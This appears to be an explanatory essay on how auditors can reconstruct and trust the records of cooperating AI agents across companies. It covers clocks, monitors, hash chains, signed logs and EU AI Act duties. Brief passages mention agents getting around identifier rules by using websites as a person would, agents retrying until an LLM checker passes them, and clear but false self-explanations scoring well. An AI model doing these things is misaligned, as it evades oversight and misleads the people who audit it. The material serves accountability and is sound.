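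The same mathematics describes secrecy. A system is opaque to an observer if the observer can never know that a secret event has happened. The supplier might want its pricing decisions to be opaque to the hospital, while the hospital wants the supplier's faults to be diagnosable. Letting the hospital see another type of event never makes faults harder to diagnose or secrets easier to keep. Opacity is harder to check than diagnosability. Bollig proves that checking it is PSPACE-complete, and all known methods for PSPACE-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case.

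### Putting events back in order

Agents without a shared clock can still recover much of the order of events by attaching counters, called logical clocks, to their messages. Leslie Lamport described the simplest kind in 1978. Each agent adds one to its counter at every event and includes the current value in every message. An agent that receives a message raises its own counter above that value if necessary. An event that could have influenced another therefore always has the lower number.

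One number per event is not enough to detect that the planning agent ordered without waiting for the stock agent's reply. If the planning agent had already counted seven events, its order would be number 8, while the stock agent's reply might be number 1. The reply would have the lower number even though the planning agent never used it.

A vector clock solves this by keeping one counter for each agent. In the runs below, the first number counts the stock agent's events and the second counts the planning agent's:

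```
Normal run
Stock agent sends reply          [1, 0]
Planning agent receives reply    [1, 1]
Planning agent places order      [1, 2]

Faulty run
Planning agent places order      [0, 1]
Stock agent sends reply          [1, 0]
Planning agent receives reply    [1, 2]
```

One event could have influenced another only if none of its numbers is higher than the other's matching number and at least one is lower. In the normal run, the reply's [1, 0] and the order's [1, 2] meet this condition, so the reply came before the order. In the faulty run, [1, 0] and [0, 1] do not meet it in either direction, so the planning agent ordered without the reply. If the counters restart for every task, the order's record alone is enough to show this, because its first number is 0.

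The vector clock may be more useful for an explanation than wall-clock time, although it does not show which event happened earlier in real time. Suppose the stock agent sends its reply at 10:00:00, the planning agent orders at 10:00:01, and the reply arrives at 10:00:02. An observer with perfect timing would see the reply sent before the order, as in a normal run. The vector clock would show that the planning agent had not received the reply when it ordered.

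A hub needs this information as much as separate observers do. Suppose that in a normal run the stock agent's record takes three seconds to reach the hub and the planning agent's record takes a tenth of a second. The hub receives the planning agent's record first, and an explainer relying on arrival order would report a fault that had not happened. Sorting by each machine's own clock works only if the clocks differ by less than the time between the two events. With vector clocks, the hub could compare the numbers regardless of which record arrived first.

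The agents could also avoid the problem by recording what they receive as well as what they send. The planning agent's log would then list the reply and the order in sequence, so the agent could identify the fault by itself. But neither method covers information that travels outside the recorded messages. For example, if someone at the storeroom telephoned the count to the hospital's buyer, neither the counters nor the logs would record the call.

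### A team that monitors itself

In the examples so far, the central observer could see everything, but one that has to guess some of the facts can do worse than the agents themselves. *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (Kaminka and Tambe, 2011) studied this with simulated helicopters in a battlefield training program.

In the main example, a scout and two attackers fly to a waypoint. All three should then switch to a plan called "wait at point", in which the attackers land and the scout flies ahead to look for the enemy. In one real run of the program, one attacker's sensor failed to detect the waypoint, so that attacker flew on with the scout. No pilot noticed, because each took the others' silence as agreement.

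Kaminka and Tambe wanted their monitor to work even when the radio failed, so they had it infer each pilot's plan from that pilot's movements. The same movement can fit more than one plan. The scout flies forward both before and after the waypoint, and an attacker may land to wait or because headquarters has ordered a halt. The monitor needed a rule for choosing between the possible plans, and there were two. One assumed as much agreement within the team as the movements allowed, and the other assumed as little as they allowed.

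Each of the three pilots could detect the waypoint or miss it, which gives eight cases. In six of them the pilots end up with different plans.

| Monitor | Assumption | Failures detected | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One attacker | Most agreement | 4 of 6 | 0 of 2 |
| One attacker | Least agreement | 6 of 6 | 2 of 2 |
| Scout | Most agreement | 6 of 6 | 0 of 2 |

The attacker's results illustrate two theorems. If the true plan is always among the possibilities the monitor considers, a monitor that assumes the most agreement never raises a false alarm, and one that assumes the least agreement never misses a failure. By another theorem, a single monitor cannot have both guarantees if it always makes the same choice from the same possibilities and chooses only by how much agreement they imply. It could apply both rules and ask for confirmation when they give different answers,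 which it would need to do in four of the eight cases.

The scout did better because it knew its own plan. Suppose the scout detects the waypoint and both attackers miss it. An attacker sees the scout flying forward, which fits the attacker's own plan, and detects nothing wrong. The scout knows that it has switched to "wait at point" and sees that both attackers are still in the air when they should have landed.

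The scout would not always be the best monitor. If it was following "wait at point" while the attackers were obeying an order to halt, it would see them on the ground, as it expected. The attackers would notice the disagreement, because under that order the scout should also have landed. Kaminka and Tambe prove that the team as a whole will detect every disagreement without false alarms if, for any two plans, at least one agent, which they call a key agent, behaves visibly differently in each. Every member has to monitor the key agents, but it can ignore the others and needs only the simple "most agreement" rule.

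The proof also assumes that no part of the team has its own separate plan. If two agents follow different plans that look the same from outside, each can believe that the other agrees with it, and the guarantee no longer holds. The distributed result does not apply to teams whose members are supposed to do different things, such as helicopters that must take turns to shoot. In these teams, a failure occurs when two agents do the same thing, and visible differences between plans no longer guarantee that someone will notice.

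Detecting a disagreement is easier than explaining it. The method can explain the missed waypoint. The failing attacker sees that the other has landed, infers that the other must have detected the waypoint, and finds that this contradicts its own belief. In another scenario, the scout called the attackers forward but its message was lost. The scout correctly detected a disagreement, but it guessed that the attackers had received an order to halt, when they were still waiting for its message. A wrong guess about a plan always led to a wrong diagnosis, even when the disagreement was real.

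The team would also miss an error that all its members share. If all three pilots fail to detect the waypoint, they fly on in agreement. The hospital's stock and planning agents likewise agreed that there were three spare pumps.

These results count against a central observer that watches from outside, but not against a hub that receives each agent's plan. Kaminka and Tambe used records of such plans to review games of simulated football. Their program read each player's plan from the log instead of inferring it, and measured how long teammates took to agree on a new plan. In games of 6,000 time steps, the 1997 team's defenders took an average of 57.5 steps to agree when the players could not communicate, and 6.8 when they could. For the 1998 team, whose players were better at observing the game for themselves, the figures were 13.0 and 4.0. The central log made the comparison easy after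 a game, but during play each agent still had to notice disagreements for itself.

### Fewer messages and a short delay

Agents can combine their knowledge without sending all of it to a hub. *Decentralised LTL monitoring* (Bauer and Falcone, 2011) presents an algorithm that lets separate monitors check a rule about the whole system. Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses rules about sequences of events with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". In the paper's example, a car must warn its driver if someone is sitting without a fastened belt while the car is above a certain speed. A central monitor would need constant readings from every seat, sent over a network that also carries critical messages.

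Each component instead has its own monitor, which starts with a copy of the whole rule and does the following at every step:

1. It adds any unfinished rules that other monitors have sent to its own.
2. It replaces each part it can check with "true" or "false" and simplifies the result.
3. It turns each part that it cannot check into a question about the past, such as "was the belt fastened one step ago?"
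4. If the result is simply "true" or "false", it reports a verdict. Otherwise, it sends any rule with an open question to a monitor that can answer the most urgent one.

Suppose the hospital requires every order to follow a stocktake made within the past day. At a step with no order, the planning agent's monitor can confirm on its own that the rule holds. When there is an order, it has to query the stock agent's monitor for the date of the stocktake. For the late pump, this query would have shown on the day of the order that the count was seven days old.

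Bauer and Falcone prove that any verdict from a local monitor is correct for the whole system. They also prove that if a central monitor would reach a verdict, a local one will reach it at most *n* steps later, where *n* is the number of components. In their example, three components have to satisfy a condition at the same moment. The components do so at step 1, and the monitors can confirm it at step 3, after two rounds of messages.

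They then simulated the algorithm on a system with three components. Each row below gives averages for 1,000 rules.

| Rules | Messages to a central monitor | Messages between separate monitors | Extra steps to a verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random, simplest | 4.1 | 1.0 | 0.27 |
| Random, most complex | 35.4 | 9.9 | 0.56 |
| A condition always holds | 291 | 11 | 0.63 |
| One event always leads to another | 1,909 | 360 | 0.26 |
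| Events lead to one another in a chain | 1,744 | 378 | 0.34 |

The separate monitors sent about a quarter as many messages as a central monitor for random rules, and between 4 and 22 per cent as many for rules based on patterns engineers commonly use. Their verdicts came less than one step later on average.

The comparison somewhat favors the separate monitors. It assumes that all three components send the central monitor a message at every step, even if nothing has changed. Components that reported only changes would send fewer messages. The number of messages is also a poor measure of how much data is sent, because a central monitor receives simple events while separate monitors exchange whole formulas, which can grow. Later comparisons with this algorithm, such as *Efficient LTL Decentralized Monitoring Framework Using Formula Simplification Table* (2018), therefore also count the bits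 sent and the memory used. According to *Efficient Decentralized LTL Monitoring Framework Using Tableau Technique* (2018), an improved version of the original tool limits how large the unfinished rules can become.

The guarantee also requires every message to arrive by the next step. Bauer and Falcone point out that some networks in cars and aircraft work this way. Messages between a hospital and its suppliers do not. If the stock agent's monitor took a week to answer, the verdict would come after the pump was late.

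A more serious limitation for an auditor is that the monitors check only the rules they start with. Each monitor needs to store only the last *n* events, which keeps it small enough for a car but leaves almost nothing for a later investigation. If nobody had written a rule about the age of stocktakes, the monitors would have reported nothing about the late pump. With a hub, an auditor could run a new query years later.

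### Explaining what may have come first

Some systems have neither a shared clock nor logical clocks. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, whose small search-and-rescue study supported explaining agents jointly, presents a method for such systems that uses each agent's own sequence of completed tasks. The method assumes that agents sharing a task all complete it at the same moment.

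Suppose robot 1 completes task A and then task C, while robot 2 completes task B, then C, then D. Because the robots share task C, both A and B must have come before D, but nothing shows whether A or B came first. This is a partial order, meaning that some pairs of tasks have no known order. The method draws it as a Hasse diagram, in which a path along the arrows from one task to another means that the first came earlier. Like a message with a logical clock, a shared task connects two sequences that would otherwise be separate.

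To answer a question such as when two robots complete task C, the program collects diagrams from many runs and marks the tasks whose order relative to C is unknown. It then uses a standard algorithm to find the shortest logical condition that separates the moments when the robots completed C from other moments. The answer uses "may" for anything that depends on an unknown order. For example, the answer might be that task A must be complete before task C, and that task B may need to be.

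Seeing task A come before task C in every run doesn't show that A must come first. The robots may need A to be complete before they can start C, or they may do A first without needing to. An investigator would have to block task A in a simulation to find out which.

The researchers tested the method in four simulated worlds where robots rescued people, collected food, moved goods in a warehouse or opened doors for one another. The largest tests had either nine agents with up to nine tasks or four agents with 19 tasks. Producing diagrams or answers from 100 runs always took less than a second.

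In the warehouse with 19 tasks, the answers to "when" questions contained no certain conditions and 153 uncertain ones. The robots' work was so loosely connected that the program could not establish an order for any of the conditions it reported. Labeling them all as uncertain is accurate, but such an answer would be of little use to the person who asked. For the nine search-and-rescue agents, the corresponding answers had nine certain and two uncertain conditions.

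The researchers compared their diagrams with a baseline that draws a separate graph for each agent. For the nine search-and-rescue agents, an average diagram had 8 nodes, while the baseline had 534. But each diagram covers only one of the 100 runs that the baseline covers. Every run produced a different diagram, so showing them all would take 800 nodes. The diagrams are much easier to read for someone who wants to know about one run, but the advantage is smaller for someone who wants to know everything the agents might do.

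Two user studies tested whether people understood the results:

- In the first, 20 people used summaries to answer questions about which robots did which tasks, how likely this was and in what order. They answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with the baseline. They rated the new summaries significantly higher for completeness but not for the other six qualities, such as satisfaction and trustworthiness.
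- The second was the search-and-rescue study mentioned above, in which the new explanations improved people's predictions for every type of question. Its 21 participants also rated the new explanations higher on all seven qualities.

Part of the improvement in predictions follows from the study design. One question asked participants to select every task that could come next, but the baseline listed only the tasks it treated as certain, so anyone who relied on it would have missed the uncertain ones. The participants came from university mailing lists and had an average age of 24 or less, so the studies provide little evidence about how a professional investigator would use a long list of possibilities.

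The robots acted separately, but one program received all their task sequences and wrote the explanations. Collecting the records in one place did not show which of two unconnected tasks came first, for the same reason that combining the two logs did not show whether the reply or the order came first. The program could only report the uncertainty, which is better than guessing.

### Where to put the checks on language-model agents

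In *Where Should Control Reside in Multi-Agent Language-Model Systems?*, Caldeira and Sinha Banerjee compared central, distributed and hybrid governance (the rules and checks that guide agents' behaviour). Their system had three agents that classified a question, looked up an answer and summarised it. They gave each version the same 50 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset based on Wikipedia.

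In the central version, one check examined the final answer. In the distributed version, each agent checked its own work and could try again if the check failed. The hybrid version skipped some checks when the system was confident about the information it had found. A language model scored the results from 0 to 1.

| Version | Helpfulness | Task completion | Relevance | Transparency | Seconds per question |
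| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Central | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 22.0 |
| Distributed | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 102.4 |
| Hybrid | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 20.9 |

The distributed version took more than four times as long as the others and scored much higher for transparency. The other differences are small for a test with 50 questions.

A language model scored "transparency" by judging how clearly the agents explained their reasoning and use of tools, so an agent could score well with a clear but false account. The same scoring software produced both the final marks and the checks that made agents try again, so some of the improvement may come from agents repeating their work until they passed its checks.

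Caldeira and Sinha Banerjee also say that a central controller can become a bottleneck and stop the whole system if it fails, while distributed systems scale better and tolerate faults but are harder to debug. These claims are plausible, but the experiment did not test them, because it always used three agents and never made one fail. The researchers expected transparency to be "high" under central governance, because one place contains the trace of every decision, and "medium to high" under distributed governance, but the distributed version scored higher in their measurements. The ratings and the scores concern different things, since having all the records in one place does not make the agents' reasons clear.

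The experiment varied who checked the work, but the platform logged every agent's actions in all three versions. An auditor would therefore have had a central log even when governance was distributed.

### What would reverse each result

Whether separate observers can explain as much as a central one depends more on what they can see and exchange than on how many there are. Changing one assumption can reverse most of these results.

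| Result | Assumption behind it | If the assumption changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate observers cannot tell whether the reply or the order came first | They have no clocks and do not exchange messages | With vector clocks, their records show whether the planning agent had the reply |
| A team detects disagreements that one monitor misses | The monitor has to guess the other agents' plans | A hub that receives the plans can compare them directly |
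| Separate monitors reach the same verdict as a central one, a few steps later | Messages arrive by the next step, and the rule exists in advance | Late messages remove the limit on the delay, and a new question may have no records left to answer it |
| Some explanations can say only "may" | The agents' records contain no common measure of time | With accurate shared times, the order becomes known, although the cause may not |
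| Distributed checks make agents more transparent | A language model's opinion of clarity counts as transparency | If explanations also have to be true, the experiment does not show which version is best |

The companies involved in the late pump have no common clock, but their agents send one another messages, so logical clocks could connect most of what happened. Each agent also has information that an outsider would have to guess. For example, someone who saw the pump leave the supplier on 9 March could not tell whether it was going by express or standard shipping, but the supplier's agent could. The hub would also know if the agent sent it that choice, but not if the supplier sent only a notice that the pump had left.

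All the formal guarantees also assume that observers report honestly. In the faulty run with the vector clocks, the hospital could rewrite two entries in the planning agent's log to make the order appear to follow the reply. The stock agent's record would not contradict this, because its reply has the stamp [1, 0] in both runs. But if the planning agent had attached its clock to the order, the supplier would still have a copy with the original stamp, [0, 1].

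## How can an auditor rely on records held by several organisations?

An auditor can use the supplier's copy of the order to correct a hospital log that someone has rewritten, but only if the auditor can see that copy and has a reason to trust it over the hospital's. The hospital, the supplier and the carrier would each keep their own records, and none would send everything to a shared hub, because the hospital has to protect its patients' information, the supplier its prices, and the carrier its other customers. This is common in systems that cross company boundaries. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel point out in *Practical accountability for distributed systems* that each administrator can observe only the machines in their own organisation, and may not want to share information with potential competitors.

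### What European law requires

The EU AI Act has detailed rules for high-risk systems. These include systems used in areas listed in its Annex III, such as hiring and education, and systems that are part of products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The provider is the organisation that develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. Four articles concern logs and explanations:

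| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs that are under its control |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs that are under its control |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain certain decisions to the people they affect |

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 12*, the logs must help people recognise when a system has become risky or changed substantially, and monitor it in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those logs must include when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who checked the result. Providers of other systems have to decide which events are relevant.

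Deployers must keep logs for at least six months, according to aai-institute. A company that kept its log for the minimum period could delete its record of the pump's delivery in mid-September.

None of the logging duties applies yet. Under a 2026 amendment, those for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. Even then, they would probably not cover the late pump, because ordering equipment and choosing shipping do not clearly fall within any listed area. If the hospital's planning agent counted as high-risk, the duties would apply to the hospital and the agent's provider, but not to the supplier, whose agent is a separate system.

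For most Annex III systems, Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision based on the system's output. According to the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 86*, the decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The law firm Steptoe lists the systems that this right does not cover, including safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas and electricity.

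Suppose the hospital used an AI system to rank emergency patients, which is an Annex III use, and the system gave someone a low priority. The hospital would have to explain the system's role, even if the ranking relied on information from another company's agent. Article 86 would not give the hospital a right to see that company's records. The right to an explanation would apply from 2 August 2026, according to the EU AI Act's *Article 86* as it stood before the amendment. It is unclear how much anyone can use this right yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and the main rules for those systems start later.

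None of these articles requires a hub. A provider that sold several agents as one system could comply by collecting all their logs in one place, and separate companies could comply by each keeping their own. But the articles don't require separate companies to use shared identifiers, so an auditor could receive several lawful logs whose entries can't be matched.

The logs may also be easy to change. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) notes that Article 12 does not prescribe cryptographic protection against tampering. Most agents write to a simple log file that a malicious tool could overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). The standards bodies ISO and IEC have been working on a standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, which could add detail that the law leaves out. It was still a draft in 2025, so companies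 should check whether it has been finalised before citing it in a contract.

### Who is able to see what an agent does

Before requesting a log, an auditor has to find out who could have kept one. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, use "visibility" for information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. They distinguish it from explaining why a system produced a particular output. They discuss three ways to improve it:

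- Agent identifiers show that an agent took part in an interaction, and may show which one. An attached "agent card" can name the people and companies responsible for it.
- Real-time monitoring checks an agent's actions as they happen and can stop some of them.
- Activity logs keep selected inputs and outputs for later investigation.

Who can apply these measures depends on who runs the agent:

| Who runs the agent | Who can see its actions | What they can do |
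| --- | --- | --- |
| A company that offers it to many users | That company sees all inputs and outputs | Attach identifiers, monitor the agent and keep logs |
| The user, on rented computers | The computer company can see very large uses | Ask the user to prove that such measures are in place |
| The user, on their own machines | Each outside service sees the requests it receives | Refuse requests from agents without identifiers |

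In the pump case, the supplier provides a service to the hospital's agent, so it could refuse any order that lacks a deadline or an identifier naming the responsible company. Chan and colleagues warn that an agent might get around such a rule by using a website as a person would, instead of the interface meant for programs.

Real-time monitoring works without storing anything, so it is of little use to an auditor who arrives later. Some companies promise business customers that they will not keep logs of their agents' inputs and outputs. This gives the customers more privacy, but if something goes wrong, the other party to the transaction may hold the only remaining record. Chan and colleagues suggest that both sides keep logs, because a service's log can record effects of a request that do not appear in the agent's own log.

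These measures can also give a few companies a lot of power. A handful of firms rent out most computing capacity, so monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much of society. If important services accepted only agents from certified companies, users could feel forced to accept those companies' terms, including excessive logging. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest limiting this requirement to high-risk services, or having an independent body issue free identifiers. They call for more research before anyone makes the measures compulsory.

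### A hash chain with three entries

A hash chain can help an auditor check whether anyone has changed a log. Each entry has a code, called a hash, which is calculated from the entry and the code before it, so every code depends on all the earlier entries. The codes below are invented and shortened. SHA-256, a common method, produces codes of 64 characters.

| Entry in the hospital's log | Original code | Code after someone edits entry 2 |
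| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. 3 March: received a count of three spare pumps | 4b1e | 4b1e |
| 2. 9 March: sent an order with no deadline | 9d07 | 61fa |
| 3. 14 March: received the pump | c832 | 0e5d |

Suppose someone at the hospital changes entry 2 so that the order has a deadline of 12 March. The new text produces the code 61fa instead of 9d07. If the person leaves the stored codes alone, anyone who recalculates them will find the mismatch. But a person who controls the log can also replace the codes for entries 2 and 3, which makes the chain consistent again even though entry 2 is false.

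To prevent this, someone outside the hospital needs a copy of the latest code. If the supplier received c832 on 14 March, a log that ends in 0e5d cannot be the one the hospital had that day. A single code protects all three entries without revealing their contents. The supplier could also use it to detect the deletion of entry 3, which the shortened chain would not show by itself.

The copy protects only what the hospital logged before sending it. If the hospital sent its latest code every evening, someone could rewrite that day's entries in the afternoon. Sending codes more often leaves less time to do this.

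### Signed records of one message

The hospital and the supplier can also use digital signatures to protect each other's records whenever they exchange a message. Each has a secret private key and a public key that anyone may have. Only the private key can produce its owner's signature, and anyone can check the signature with the public key.

Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, combine signatures with hash chains. With their method, the pump order would work like this:

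1. The planning agent logs the order and calculates the entry's code, 9d07.
2. It sends the order with the entry's number, the previous code, and a signature that covers the number and 9d07.
3. The supplier's agent recalculates the code from the order and checks the signature. If the signature is wrong, it discards the message.
4. The supplier's agent logs the order's arrival and returns an acknowledgement, with a signature that covers the code of its own new entry.

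Each company now has proof that the other logged the message. If the hospital later deletes entry 2 or adds a deadline to it, the supplier can produce the hospital's signature on 9d07. The hospital's altered log won't produce that code, so the auditor knows that the hospital changed its records. If the supplier deletes its record of the order's arrival, the hospital can use the acknowledgement in the same way. Without signatures, the auditor would only know that the two logs disagreed.

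A dishonest company could still keep two logs. The hospital could continue the original log with the supplier and start a second one for the carrier and the auditor, in which the order has a deadline. Each log would look consistent to anyone who saw only that one. To catch this, someone has to collect signed codes from all the hospital's partners and ask the hospital for one log that contains every code, which it can produce only if it never split its log.

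### PeerReview

In PeerReview, other machines called witnesses collect the signed codes. Each witness regularly fetches new entries from the log of the machine it monitors. The witness feeds the recorded inputs into a reference implementation, a trusted copy of the software the machine is supposed to run, and compares the results with the recorded outputs. Any difference is evidence of a fault, and the signatures let other machines check that evidence.

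A witness exposes a machine when it has proof of misbehaviour, and suspects a machine that has not answered a request. PeerReview guarantees that:

- if a machine breaks the rules in a way that affects a correct machine, every correct machine will eventually expose or permanently suspect at least one of the machines involved
- if a machine never acknowledges a message from a correct machine, every correct machine will eventually suspect it
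- no correct machine will ever expose another correct machine or suspect it forever.

These guarantees rest on six assumptions, some of which would be hard to meet in the pump case.

| Assumption | Would it hold for the pump's agents? |
| --- | --- |
| The same inputs always produce the same outputs | Often not, if an agent uses a language model |
| A message arrives eventually if the sender keeps resending it | Probably |
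| Nobody can find two texts with the same hash | Yes, with a modern method |
| Every machine has a signing key tied to one identity | Yes, if the companies set this up |
| Witnesses have a reference implementation | Unlikely, since the supplier may not share its software |
| A machine or at least one of its witnesses is correct | It depends on who chooses the witnesses |

Haeberlen and colleagues record the starting value of a random number generator so that a witness can reproduce the same sequence. A company that rents access to a language model may not control that value. It could record the model's answer and have the witness reuse it, but the witness would then check everything except that answer, which is the most important choice.

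Companies can also use the protected records without replaying them. Haeberlen and colleagues suggest checking records against a formal specification, or letting a court inspect them after a disputed election. The hospital could use the first method to check that every order has a deadline, which is more realistic than running the supplier's agent.

The researchers tested PeerReview on an email service, a file service and a video-streaming service. In one email test, three faulty machines reported that a stored object did not exist. Their witnesses exposed them after the first false reply, and the service restored the object from an archive. In a streaming test with 100 clients, one client tried to receive video without passing it on. The other clients stopped sending it video when it forwarded nothing, and when it forwarded video only after a challenge, it sent more data than if it had cooperated.

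These checks can slow machines down and add network traffic. With two witnesses for each machine, file servers could handle only about a third as many requests, because each server also had to replay the work of two others. During short bursts of requests, they ran at nearly full speed by postponing the checks. With five witnesses, average traffic in the email service rose from 18 to 80.5 kilobits per second for each machine. Signatures added about 1.5 milliseconds to a request and its reply on the hardware of the time, which would be negligible for an agent that spends several seconds on each step.

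The number of messages PeerReview needs to catch every fault grows with the square of the number of machines, which limits the system to hundreds of machines. The number grows much more slowly if auditors accept a small chance of missing a fault. Either way, the messages would hardly burden three companies that exchange a few hundred orders a day.

PeerReview would probably not have exposed anyone over the late pump. If the planning agent's ordinary software left out the deadline, the reference copy would leave it out too, so the witness would find no difference. Haeberlen and colleagues acknowledge that an action can defeat the purpose of a system's rules without breaking them. The hospital would get reliable records of what happened but would still have to work out which part of its software to change.

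### A recorder for AI agents

Agent Flight Recorder applies hash chains to agents that use tools. Each record has eight parts: the action the agent proposed, the rules it was checked against, any human approval, what actually ran, its effects, the information the agent used, the software versions, and who delegated the task. The delegation part includes the hash of the other agent's record of the request. The supplier's record of its shipping choice could therefore point to the exact order in the hospital's log.

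The recorder deliberately omits the model's written reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that this reasoning differs between models and raises privacy concerns, and that the model's owner may forbid customers to log it. An auditor therefore loses a possible clue to why the agent acted, although the reasoning may have been false.

The recorder protects its records in batches, usually of 100. It combines their hashes in pairs and repeats this with the results until one hash remains, forming a structure called a Merkle tree. To prove that a record belongs to a batch of 100, the supplier would show the auditor that record and seven hashes, and could keep the other 99 records private. The recorder links each batch's final hash to the previous one and publishes the result on a blockchain, a public ledger maintained by many computers. Anyone can then check a record without trusting the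 company that kept it.

Each record can also have its own encryption key. The supplier could then give the auditor the key to the record of its shipping choice without revealing what it sold to other customers that day. But anyone who obtained the key for the whole batch could read all 100 records. The supplier decides which records to unlock, and the auditor has no proof that a locked record is irrelevant.

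The researchers altered a log of 10,000 artificial events at ten positions, including the last two. A hash chain alone revealed nine of the ten edits. It missed the edit to the final entry because there was no later code to check that entry against. Adding batches revealed all ten. Neither measure could detect a log split into two versions, but the published codes revealed all ten splits. The edits left the other codes unchanged, so they were easier to detect than edits by someone who also recalculated the chain.

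Recording an event typically took about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes. For 100,000 events in batches of 100, Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing the codes would cost $2.30 on a network connected to Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Most of the tests used artificial events. The test on real agents used only 38 events, all from programming tasks without delegation.

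The structured records were also easier to search than plain text. A text search for the safety check on a harmful action returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search of the structured records returned only the correct one. However, the researchers planted the failures and wrote the searches themselves. They compared the recorder with plain text rather than an established tracing tool, which would also have searchable fields.

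The pump's three companies would probably not need a blockchain. According to the researchers' own comparison, a blockchain is most useful to parties that have not agreed on a neutral party to trust. The hospital and the supplier already have a contract, so they could name a timestamping service in it or send each other their latest codes every day.

An aircraft's flight recorder is also protected because its manufacturer builds and seals it, and an independent investigator supervises its opening. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares an agent operator's own tamper-evident log to a logbook written by the crew. It proposes adding special hardware that measures the software writing the log, so that an outsider can confirm that the operator is using the software it claims to use. In the hospital's case, this would make it harder to swap the recorder for one that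 falsifies records.

### Showing that an action was allowed

Auditors often need to know whether an agent had permission to act, but the rules on permission can be confidential. *JustAct* (Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen, 2025) gives the example of a rule that requires a company to prove that a patient, Pam, consented to the use of the file "cancer_patient_55.csv". Anyone who saw this rule would learn something private about Pam, so the companies can't send every rule to everyone.

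With JustAct, agents share two kinds of rules. Agreements are general, change rarely and are known to everyone involved. Statements cover specific matters, such as one person's consent to share X-rays with European hospitals, and their authors send them only to the agents that need them. An agent that wants to act must build a justification from an agreement and enough statements to prove that the action is allowed. An auditor can check this justification without seeing any other statements.

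This works because the rules are in a formal language in which the same rules always lead to the same conclusions. Esterhuyse and colleagues prove that if an action is permitted now, later statements and changes to agreements cannot overturn that decision. They tested an implementation by recreating scenarios from Brane, an existing system for processing medical data across organisations.

For the pump order, the companies could agree that the supplier may use standard shipping when an order has no deadline. The supplier's agent would attach this agreement and the hospital's order to its decision as proof that standard shipping was allowed. An auditor could check this proof without seeing the supplier's prices or other orders. But if the agreement also allowed express shipping, the proof would not show why the agent chose standard.

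### What an intact record leaves out

A log can pass every check and still be wrong. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. Inspecting its messages cannot reveal the error, though a nearby station's readings might. The stock agent's old count could likewise have a valid signature and an unbroken chain.

A hash chain also cannot contain an event that was never submitted to it, such as a change made by telephone, and Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their system does not guarantee complete records. An auditor can find some gaps by checking the records of the other party to an exchange, but not if the missing event happened entirely inside one company.

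Missing information is particularly hard to notice without knowing what should be there. Waks and Glocker (2026), in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, created eight faulty research studies and gave each to 18 versions of language models. When a study contradicted itself, 16 to 18 flagged the fault. Only one flagged a missing file of results, and two flagged a missing description of how the data had been divided. A program that also had the approved plan for each study detected all eight faults, but it had a rule written for each one, so it was not a fair comparison with the models. An auditor who has not seen the hospital's rules would also find it hard to notice that the order is missing a deadline.

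Companies can also lie together, just as a hub's replicas can fail together. Suppose the supplier handed the pump to the carrier a day late, and both signed records with the earlier date. Their logs would match, and each company's signature would support the other's false date. Witnesses help only if at least one is honest, so the hospital would have good reason to insist on a witness that did not depend on the supplier for work.

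Finally, if the supplier lost its records and had no backup, the published codes would prove only that a log had existed.

### How much one company should see of another

The late pump looks like a case with four agents, but the supplier may have several more behind the one that receives orders. Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, measure how much of such a system a person can inspect. If *E* is the set of connections in the system, and *E*<sub>h</sub> is the set of connections visible to person *h*, then

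*I*<sub>h</sub> = |*E*<sub>h</sub>| / |*E*|.

Suppose the supplier's ordering agent consults a pricing agent, which consults a shipping agent. This adds two connections to the three that link the stock agent to the planning agent, the planning agent to the supplier, and the supplier to the carrier. The hospital takes part in two of the five, so *I*<sub>h</sub> is 0.4. If the pricing agent removed express shipping from the options because it was expensive, the hospital would not know which agent to ask about.

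Ruan and Zhang, who work for a blockchain foundation, propose recording every connection on a public ledger. This would raise *I*<sub>h</sub> to 1, but what happens inside each agent would stay hidden, so someone could see all five connections and still not know what the pricing agent did to the options. The ledger would also show competitors how the supplier organises its business.

The auditor needs to see the supplier's internal connections, but the hospital and the public usually do not. Chan and colleagues suggest varying both the level of detail and the number of records available. The detail could range from overall totals to entries that identify people. Access could cover all records, only the results of approved searches, or only particular entries that someone has given a good reason to see. An auditor investigating the late pump could start by requesting the entries linked to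 the order. If those showed that the pricing agent had limited the choices, the auditor would have a specific reason to request that agent's records too.

However, an auditor who can see the entries for only one order would miss a pattern such as the supplier's agent always choosing the first option on its list. The supplier could let the auditor search many orders with the customers' names removed, or provide totals for how often the agent chose each option. Totals reveal less about customers, but an auditor who cannot see the underlying entries has to trust that the supplier counted correctly.

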